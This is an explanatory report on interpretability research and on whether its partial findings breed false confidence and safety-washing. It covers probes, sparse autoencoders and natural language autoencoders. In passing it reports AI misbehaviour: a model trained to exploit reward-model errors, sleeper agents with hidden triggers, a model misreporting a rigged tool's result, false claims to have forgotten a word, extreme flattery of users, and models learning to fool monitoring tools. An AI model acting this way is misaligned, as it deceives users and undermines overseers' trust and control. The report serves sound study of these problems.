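# False confidence and safety-washing from partial interpretability results

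## What interpretability research finds and why its findings are partial

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Some developers now use its methods to examine new models before release. The results are true but partial, because each covers only some of a model's parts, inputs or behaviours. Critics fear that such findings produce false confidence, meaning more confidence in a model's safety than the evidence warrants. They also accuse some developers of safety-washing, which means presenting work so that a developer or product looks safer than the work shows, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

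### Why a readable model is still a black box

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, is a huge collection of numbers called *parameters*, which stay fixed once training ends. The model uses them to compute other numbers, called *activations*, as it processes an input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is represented by a list of thousands of activations, which a stack of layers alters one layer at a time. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. Anyone who has the model's files can print out any of these numbers, so a model is far easier to observe than a brain.

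There is no record of what the numbers inside a language model stand for. Programmers write ordinary software line by line and can usually say what a given line is for, but nobody writes the rules by which a language model translates a sentence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. This is why language models are called "black boxes", though the name is slightly misleading because researchers can see the numbers inside but have trouble interpreting them.

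Researchers who examined neurons one at a time found that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over many of them. In a three-neuron illustration from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". An observer who knows only that neuron 1 is active cannot tell whether the concept is "cat" or "chair". A pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name is called a *feature*, and much of the field's work consists of finding features.

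Even when researchers have identified a model's concepts, the model may connect them in a way no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. They also cite image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Tests of a model's outputs can easily miss such methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways.

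### The tools

The main tools differ in what they produce from a model's activations. The simplest, a *probe*, is a small classifier that researchers train to detect whether a property is present. One basic method is to average the activations from many texts about cats and treat the average as a direction in space. In a toy example on Astral Codex Ten, that direction is [0.8, 0, 0.35]. Later activations that point the same way count as evidence of cat-related content. High accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information from the activations, but the model itself may never use it. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property.

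A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate small network that breaks activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once. Its encoder converts a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *z* that is almost all zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the original as *h* ≈ *b* + *Dz*, where *b* is a constant and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many features active. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. In an early demonstration on a model with 512 neurons, they found a feature they labelled "God".

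To see how features combine, researchers draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of each feature's estimated effect on one output. They estimate these effects from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity changes another. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such a graph to study a puzzling response from Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model was given an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that testers had rigged to return 492. It answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The "ends in 91" feature was active from the time the model processed the question, so the model had computed the answer before it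 called the tool.

That work mainly concerns a newer device, the *natural language autoencoder*, which turns activations into readable text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. A second, truncated copy, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, with a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on a rhyming couplet whose first line ends "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, and Opus 4.6 then ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed as intended roughly half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".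 The descriptions also contain invented details, such as lines of verse that are not in the prompt.

The *Jacobian lens*, also from Anthropic and also published in 2026, produces a list of words: those that the current activations make the model more likely to say later. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, and here it records how a small change in each activation at one layer shifts each activation at the last layer. For a layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average this table over token positions and a thousand prompts:

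*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all positions *t′* at or after *t*.

The averaging separates the model's general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by *J*(ℓ) and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones.

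Two older tools come from ordinary machine learning, where models often predict something like loan default from a table of facts about an applicant. *SHAP values* divide one prediction among its inputs. Suppose a bank's model gives the average applicant a 10% risk of default and one applicant 25%. SHAP might assign 14 percentage points of the difference to missed payments and 4 to a short job history, and subtract 3 for a high income. The method, which borrows from game theory, reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages the results over every possible order. This shows which inputs mattered but not what the model did with them, so SHAP falls outside interpretability in the strict sense used here.

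A *generalized additive model* needs no separate explanation, because people can read the model itself. Its basic form adds up one curve per input, as in score = constant + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(income) + … A user can see from the age curve what any given age contributes. However, the basic form cannot represent an effect of age that depends on income unless the designer adds a term for it. Nobody has found a way to write a modern language model as a sum of readable curves.

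### Four ways in which a finding is partial

A finding from any interpretability tool for language models can be partial in four ways, and fixing one does not help with the others.

An interpretability result may cover only part of the model. A natural language autoencoder reads a single layer, and what it finds can depend on which layer that is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested theirs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training. An autoencoder placed just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. Autoencoders placed two-thirds of the way through produced no such descriptions, although theirs often mentioned particular biased habits. The Jacobian lens works with single tokens, so it is poor at handling concepts that need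 several, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also estimate that the part of an activation they can express using at most a few dozen words never accounts for more than 10% of the activation's variance.

An interpretability finding may cover only some inputs, because researchers build these tools from samples of text. A probe built from texts about pet cats may miss cats used as a metaphor. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one. Long transcripts limit coverage further, because a natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Applying it to every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to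 choose passages.

An interpretability finding may cover only some behaviours. A probe for one property does not measure others, and an account of how a model rhymes does not explain how it does sums. Some kinds of behaviour are also more likely to be explained than others. Most methods for tracing a computation account for the choice of one specific token, according to Barez and colleagues, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace. Much of what people want to know about an AI agent, such as whether it is carrying out a plan, concerns behaviour over many tokens.

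Finally, a finding may describe an approximation of the model. The Jacobian lens replaces all the remaining layers with one averaged table. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, and researchers can measure how much this worsens the model's predictions by feeding the rebuilt activations back into it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which an autoencoder with 16 million features was inserted into GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The comparable measure for natural language autoencoders is the share of variance in the activations that the rebuilt version captures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8.

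At least some of what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct has structure, since researchers can partly predict the error from the original activations. An inactive feature also doesn't show that the information is absent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, explains that a narrower feature can take over part of a broader one's role, so that the broad feature stays inactive while the concept is present. The review also separates three easily confused claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a feature has a sensible description, that it is useful for some task, and that the original model computes with it.

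The rabbit result is partial in all of these senses. It concerns one layer, one couplet and one habit of rhyming, and the verbal description omits some of what the activation contains. It is still a real finding, because changing the activations at that line break changed the rhyme.

### From reverse-engineering to auditing

People have looked inside neural networks since at least the 1980s, but the modern hope of reverse-engineering them completely dates from around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues proposed treating a network as features joined by understandable algorithms, which they called circuits. Early successes with language came mostly from small models and narrow tasks. In 2023 sparse autoencoders seemed to remove the main obstacle, superposition, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters.

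Sparse autoencoders soon proved disappointing. According to the account on Astral Codex Ten, different teams mapped the same model and got different maps, and a feature labelled "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes built on sparse-autoencoder features with logistic regression, a simpler statistical method that long predates deep learning. Averaged over datasets, the sparse-autoencoder probes did worse in every setting the researchers tried. Some early results had looked better, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers improved the methods they were comparing against.

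The field then divided over its aims. One camp, which Barez and colleagues call pragmatic, stopped treating full understanding as a precondition and now measures progress on concrete safety tasks, using any method that works. The ambitious camp still seeks full understanding because it believes nothing less could rule out hidden failures, though its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. The tools of 2026 fit the pragmatic programme better. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where they led researchers to a batch of faulty training data. Because individual statements in the autoencoders' descriptions are often false, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes, then checking any hypothesis by other means, such as an attribution graph or a search of the training data.

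## The argument that partial findings create false confidence

Researchers who use natural language autoencoders know that many statements in the descriptions these tools produce are false, and they can check them by other means. An executive, official or customer who hears that a company can read its model's thoughts cannot make those checks. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, warned that the field gives people a "false sense of control", and he thought researchers were at risk of it too.

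Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, used himself as an example. He had once spent five hours studying induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, and had come away believing he understood much more than he did. He also thought it was hard to know which interpretability results to trust. For example, he considered most techniques for highlighting the pixels an image model relied on to be misleading. He suspected that some safety research at the big AI companies exists to make their work on more capable models look legitimate. He conceded that some of these points apply to other safety research, but thought they applied particularly well to interpretability. When he reviewed the essay more than a year later, he put the chance that he had been right about the false sense of control at 70% to 90%. By then he had mostly dropped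 a separate warning that interpretability would help companies build more capable models.

Other critics have added to the complaint. Some argue that interpretability may reveal only shallow problems, and so raise operators' confidence in a model whose deeper problems remain. Others charge that AI companies advertise their safety work to avoid stricter rules and to attract idealistic engineers. Together these complaints make an argument with four premises:

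1. Interpretability findings do not establish that a model is safe.
2. People who hear about the findings take them to show more than they do.
3. The extra confidence changes decisions about deployment or regulation.
4. The risk this adds is greater than the risk that the findings help remove.

If all four are true, partial findings make AI more dangerous on balance. If only the first two are true, some people have mistaken beliefs, but those beliefs have no consequences. If only the first three are true, the findings do some harm, but they may still be worth having because they expose faults.

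### False confidence, safety-washing and their neighbours

Safety-washing is something a speaker does, and it doesn't always produce false confidence, because the audience may see through a slanted report. An audience can also become falsely confident by misreading an honest report.

Suppose a company builds a probe that detects 90 out of 100 planted lies in short English chats, and describes the test accurately in a technical paper. A hospital manager reads the paper, decides that the model will never deceive a doctor, and buys the model. She has false confidence, although the company told her nothing untrue. The company is safety-washing if it puts the 90% figure at the top of its launch page and leaves out that the product on sale runs without the probe. It is hyping the research if the chief executive predicts that the probe will lead to a complete theory of machine minds within two years,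 because that exaggerates the promise of the research without describing the product as safe. The company has made an honest error if the true figure was 60, the test gave 90 because some training examples had slipped into it, and the researchers publish a correction as soon as they notice. It has lied if it measured 60 and reported 90.

Safety-washing, like greenwashing, doesn't require an intention to deceive. Greenwashing makes a company look kinder to the environment than it is, and *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed the newer name by analogy, though one reader remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. Scholl's main example of greenwashing was a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on advertising it. He also mentioned hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels. These probably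 do a little good, and some of the people who put them up are surely sincere. Similarly, researchers can do sincere and useful interpretability work that still makes a company look safer than it is.

*Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the term to companies that mislead people about how much they prioritise safety. It lists several harms, including a false sense of security and a weaker incentive to improve, because a company that can win public approval with a label has less reason to do the expensive work. A commenter objected that the comparison with greenwashing fails because anyone can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The term could then be used to attack anyone who prefers a different approach. This is a good reason to tie the charge to a particular claim and the evidence for it, since a critic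 can show that a launch page overstates a probe's results without knowing how to make AI safe.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the same word for a different problem, the presentation of capability gains as safety gains. They gathered chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

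About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly tracked capability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a company could train a larger model, watch its score rise and announce progress on honesty. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues left out research on transparency, the area closest to interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks, so their figures don't measure how often interpretability results mislead. They use "safety-washing" for cases where a test measures something other than safety. This report also uses it for cases where a test measures what its makers intended but a company presents the result misleadingly.

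### What would support each premise

A finding does not establish that a model is safe if an unsafe model could have produced the same finding. Segerie gives the example of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. If researchers train a sparse autoencoder on text without the trigger, he argues, they will find no feature for the hidden behaviour. A feature that they do find may be ambiguous. For example, a feature related to lying could represent the concept of lies or the ability to lie, rather than an actual lie. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, points out that nobody can trace a phrase in a natural language autoencoder's description back to the part of the activation that prompted it. The description might include a thought about being tested that the activation does not contain.

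Defenders of interpretability can grant all this about present tools and still reject the stronger claim that such research will never make much difference to safety. To answer that claim, they need only one plausible way for the research to succeed. One proposal is that neural networks may be like bridges, in that engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel. Large-scale behaviours such as deception may depend little on small-scale details, and only a few such behaviours may be active at any one token. If so, a monitor could check every token for deception without anyone understanding every neuron. Even the proposal's supporters don't say this is more likely than not. The possibility is a reason to continue the research, but not a reason for confidence in a model released today.

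The claim that audiences read too much into findings needs evidence about what people believe. Showing that an explanation raised their confidence isn't enough, because good evidence should raise it. An experimenter has to check whether confidence rose more than the explanation justifies, for example by giving some people a correct explanation and others an equally fluent false one. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) warn in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI. Outsiders would struggle to catch such explanations because very few people can judge a diagram of a model's internal circuits, whereas most can read a transcript of a chatbot misbehaving and form their own opinion.

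Caveats are a weak protection against false confidence, judging by what has happened to benchmarks. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, includes ambiguous questions, where the unbiased answer is that there is no way to tell, and clear questions, which give enough information to answer. Its creators presented the clear questions as a point of comparison. Scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety metric, and concluded that a benchmark's creators have little power over how others use it. This is evidence about companies rather than readers, but readers can't take a caveat into account if companies leave it out.

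Audiences may also trust interpretability too little. In Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, Ryan Greenblatt imagines a tool that decodes deceptive reasoning in a model that has done nothing visibly wrong. He doubts that this would persuade the relevant people to do anything as expensive as withdrawing the model, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support. He thinks they would need to see bad behaviour that they could understand for themselves, though interpretability might help researchers find it.

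Greenblatt's argument concerns how companies respond to bad news. A company may demand much stronger proof before withdrawing a product than before releasing one it already wants to sell. The same kind of evidence could then be too weak to stop a launch but strong enough to reassure everyone about it. Experimenters could test this by showing officials two equally reliable probe results, one alarming and one reassuring, and measuring how much each changes their minds.

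Confidence in a system's safety could lead companies and governments to allow a deployment they would otherwise have delayed. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2025) describes how this could happen in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Some safety problems are "legible", meaning that company leaders and policymakers can understand them and are unlikely to allow deployment while they appear unsolved. Others are so obscure that leaders may go ahead without solving them. Work on the legible problems can therefore bring deployment forward while the obscure ones remain. In Dai's account, the decision depends on whether a problem appears solved to the people deciding, so a persuasive but partial interpretability result could lead them to allow release before the problem is actually solved.

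Leaders may not be as cautious as Dai assumes. If competition would push a company to release a model it knew was seriously dangerous, extra confidence wouldn't change the outcome. A press release that mentions interpretability is not proof that the findings influenced the launch, since the company may have decided to launch before anyone looked inside the model. Better evidence would be an internal record showing that managers dropped a test or relaxed a safeguard because of an interpretability finding, which would be moral hazard. For regulation, the equivalent would be a lawmaker citing such a finding as the reason for supporting a weaker rule than they had previously favoured.

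The last premise requires comparing harm with benefit. Suppose that reassuring findings lead one developer in ten to skip a test, and that the test would have caught a serious fault in one model in twenty. One extra faulty model in every 200 then gets through. If interpretability also exposes, in one model in fifty, an equally serious fault that nobody would otherwise have found, the research prevents four times as much harm as it causes. If behavioural tests would have caught all those faults anyway, the research does only harm. These numbers are invented, but they show that the result depends heavily on what other methods would have found.

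By August 2025, interpretability had brought few safety benefits. Potts (2025), an enthusiast for the field, judged in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that gains in safety had come mostly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. His example was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, no examination of the model's internals played a part. Potts still favoured serious long-term investment in interpretability because he expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose. His assessment predates the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which natural language autoencoders led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data.

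### Whether the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if it would also condemn things that are clearly worth doing. For example, testing whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb gives its developer a number to advertise that may reassure people more than it should, but nobody concludes that developers should stop testing.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made this kind of objection in a comment on Segerie's essay. He was answering two of its other complaints: that interpretability could help make models more capable, and that training a model against an interpretability tool may teach it to fool the tool. He wrote that both seem to apply to any technique for building AI that does what people intend. The complaint about false confidence is at least as general. Richard Ngo, another commenter, rejected the general argument that people shouldn't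 do useful work because it will encourage others to do bad things. He allowed that such arguments are sometimes correct in theory, but thought that in practice they often lead people to reject good work because it is imperfect. He also saw interpretability as the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, which he thought safety by design would depend on.

Dai accepts the wider conclusion that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, whatever methods the researchers use. Most people in the field would find that hard to accept, and the objection is strong against anyone who wants interpretability research to stop. It doesn't count against the more modest conclusion that developers shouldn't present partial findings as proof of safety, because that advice is sensible for behavioural tests too.

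Critics who single out interpretability reply that, unlike other safety work, it promises understanding. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* observes that policymakers and the public tend to assume interpretability would be a good thing, and traces the field's appeal to the idea that "to know is to control". The limits of a claim to understand a model are harder to see than those of a behavioural test. It is fairly obvious that testers who ask a hundred questions leave many others unasked, but someone who understands a machine can usually predict what it will do in new situations. A reader who hears that researchers understand how a model plans a rhyme may therefore assume that they would also know if it were planning something harmful.

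Tools that produce readable text probably make this mistake easier. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that natural language autoencoders fail as a way of understanding a model and may also fail as safety tools. It also warns that researchers who judge their tools by whether some safety measure improves may stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model. If so, the field could keep its reputation for explaining models while explaining them less and less.

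The reply is plausible, but it rests on a claim about readers that needs testing. Researchers could tell one group that a model had passed a behavioural test, tell another that an equally reliable examination of its internals had found nothing wrong, and compare how much each group trusted the model. Greenblatt's argument suggests that people might give internal evidence less weight, at least when it is alarming, and the benchmark study by Ren and colleagues gives reason to think behavioural tests can mislead people too. If both groups trusted the model equally, the four premises could still be true of interpretability, but the warning would apply to safety evidence in general.

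## What it means to understand a neural network, from one feature to the whole model

People who say that they understand a neural network may have found one concept inside it, or they may mean that they know everything it could do. At least six different claims go by the name of understanding:

1. The model represents some concept, such as deception.
2. That representation affects what the model does.
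3. Researchers know the steps that led to one particular output.
4. They can explain a kind of behaviour across many inputs.
5. They can predict what the model will do on inputs unlike those they have studied.
6. The model contains no dangerous mechanism.

A researcher can have excellent evidence for any one of these and still be wrong about the next. For example, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in March 2024. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, including features for secrecy, manipulating people, biding one's time, and "treacherous turns", in which an apparent ally betrays someone. The researchers thought these features might matter for safety, but warned readers not to read too much into their existence. They pointed out that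 knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying are different things.

### Six claims about deception

To show that a model represents a concept, researchers have to find a pattern of activations that appears when the concept is present and not otherwise. Templeton and colleagues had another model rate about a thousand activations for each of four simple features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the label well. It was harder to measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept comes up.

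The researchers published examples of the texts that most strongly activated the deception features. The feature for biding time responded to dialogue about waiting for revenge, and the one for treacherous turns responded to complaints about companies that bring in advertisements once they dominate a market. Sonnet evidently represents betrayal by people, as it must to follow a spy novel or a report of a fraud trial, but these examples are not evidence of whether Sonnet itself is honest.

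A model can also represent a concept without using it, so the next test is to change the representation and see whether the output changes. Researchers can "clamp" a feature, holding its activation at a chosen value. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, Sonnet planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. The feature can therefore influence deceptive output. But it may never reach such a value without clamping, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature causes lies in ordinary use. The researchers also clamped a feature for hatred and slurs, which produced racist text, but they said this did not mean that the model would write such things when operating normally.

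They also studied a falsehood that Sonnet produced without any clamping. When a user asked it to forget a word, Sonnet said that it had, although a language model cannot delete a word from the conversation. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. Clamping this feature to twice its maximum made Sonnet repeat the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. Both interventions prevented the falsehood, but that doesn't show how it arose.

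An account of the steps behind an output has to name the intermediate results and show that removing each one changes the output as expected. The 2024 paper does this for a sentence that Sonnet had to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, Sacramento. The researchers switched off the active features one at a time and measured how much each removal lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features that mattered most were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. A short list of the most active features would have left out two of these, since the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. When the researchers asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected.

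The researchers called this example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the method revealed no interesting steps at the middle layer. They did not claim to have understood deception in this way. They wrote that a satisfactory analysis of the safety-related features would probably require understanding the circuits those features belong to.

Even a complete account of one lie might not apply to another, because false statements can have quite different causes. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored its rigged calculation tool, it gave an answer it had already worked out. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore thought the model was registering the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. An explanation of why Sonnet claims to forget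 words would probably not cover this case. To explain a model's lying in general, researchers would need to settle on an account, take a fair sample of the model's false statements, and count how many the account fits.

An explanation that fits every known case can still fail on new ones. To test it, researchers need to write down predictions before running the model on unfamiliar inputs, and those predictions need to be more accurate than the guesses of someone who has only read the model's past replies. The comparison is necessary because people can often predict behaviour without understanding it. For example, anyone who has seen Sonnet claim to forget one word can guess that it will claim to forget another.

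Templeton and colleagues hoped that interpretability might one day show whether a model that appears safe in training will also be safe in use. Its findings would then have to hold on inputs unlike those the researchers had studied. They found it encouraging that features learned from text alone also responded to images. A feature for software backdoors, for example, was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery concealing a USB drive. This shows that a feature can respond to its concept in an unfamiliar form, but not what the model will do next. They left open which features become active when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety training, or when developers have trained it as a sleeper agent.

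Finally, accurate predictions on a thousand new inputs don't rule out a mechanism that operates only on some other input. To rule out every dangerous mechanism, researchers would have to search the whole model and have evidence that the search would have found such a mechanism if there were one. The 2024 search covered a single layer. About 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

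Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing, and a secret trigger for bad behaviour would presumably be rare. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding a dedicated feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take around a billion working features, and they had about 12 million. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that getting one with their methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. They also said their work had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety. Their evidence supports the claims that Sonnet represents deception and that these representations can affect its replies, but it does not support any of the other four claims.

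### Plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Each of these claims also depends on a faithful explanation, one that matches what the model computes. Readers can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces them. A label such as "secrecy" is plausible if it fits the few passages printed beneath it, but the model may not use the feature to represent secrecy. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether it does.

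One partial check on an interpretability method is to apply it to a network that has nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the scientists had made many comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance. The AI counterpart of the salmon is a randomly initialised network, whose parameters are still random because it has not been trained.

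The paper cites studies in which several kinds of method produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Maps of the pixels that supposedly matter to an image model can still look sensible after researchers randomise its parameters. Probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits fail in similar ways. In very small networks, where researchers could check every candidate circuit, they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the network was random.

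*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also reports new experiments with probes. In one, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. They used 1,000 sentences and compared the trained model with 100 copies whose parameters they had randomised. Probes on the trained model did far better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Their accuracy therefore does not show that BERT had worked out the sentiment. The words of a review carry much of its sentiment, and enough of that information survives random layers for a probe to detect it. In a similar test on parts of speech, probes on the trained model beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

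The trained network did better in a test of geographical knowledge. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that Pythia-160m, a small open model, computed for their names. Before the first layer, a probe already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the probe's score on the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above its score on the random ones. Training had evidently added some geographical structure, but comparing the probe only with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

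In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. They then automatically scored 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model labelled each feature using texts that activated it, then used the label to judge whether tokens marked in other texts also activated the feature. With the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. A control in which every token received fresh random activations scored close to chance, so the measure could detect a complete lack of structure.

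A good score shows that a label fits a feature, and simple features are easy to label. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens at every depth, while features in the trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Two earlier studies, one of one-layer language models and one of models that play chess, had found a clear advantage for trained networks. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders have found something real in trained models, but they do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing real.

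Defenders of the 2024 paper can add that a random network cannot write a sentence, whereas Sonnet produced a plan to lie when researchers clamped its secrecy feature. This is a good reply to the charge that the features were pure artefacts, since clamping them changed Sonnet's answers in ways that matched their labels. It doesn't settle whether the features are the units Sonnet computes with.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on real language models but fixed some of the autoencoders' parts at random values, or kept them close to random starting points. These partly random versions scored 0.87 on the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of precise edits to the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, against 0.72. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder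 has found the model's own concepts. However, some of the versions were less random than they sound. In one, a feature's direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, enough for it to point partly towards a real concept.

Because nobody has a list of a real model's true features, Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare. They tested four designs of sparse autoencoder, all of which captured about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. In an easier version where all features were equally common, the best design recovered nearly every feature, but another recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Real models may differ from this artificial data, but the result shows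 that an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of their features. The autoencoders in the 2024 paper captured at least 65% of the variance.

Researchers can also be misled by interpretability illusions, which are explanations that look valid but do not reflect the network's computation. One cause is redundancy. Suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, either of which is enough to make it flatter the user. A researcher who switches off everything except A still sees flattery and concludes that A explains it. A colleague does the same with B. Both explanations pass a common test for circuits, and neither is simpler than the other. If the developer then removes A, believing it is the only cause, B will continue to produce the flattery.

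*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a case of this kind and shows that interventions on single components can distinguish between the explanations. It treats redundancy as a deeper problem than the false positives in the dead salmon study, which a statistical correction would have removed. It also identifies a simpler error, in which researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, such as treating a probe's success as evidence that the network computes the concept.

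### Invented details in readable descriptions

Natural language autoencoders produce text that reads like an account of a model's thoughts, partly because of how their training begins. Researchers first train the two halves of the autoencoder on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this request "deliberately leads the witness". The verbaliser therefore learns to write in the style of a model's thoughts before training rewards it for helping to rebuild an activation.

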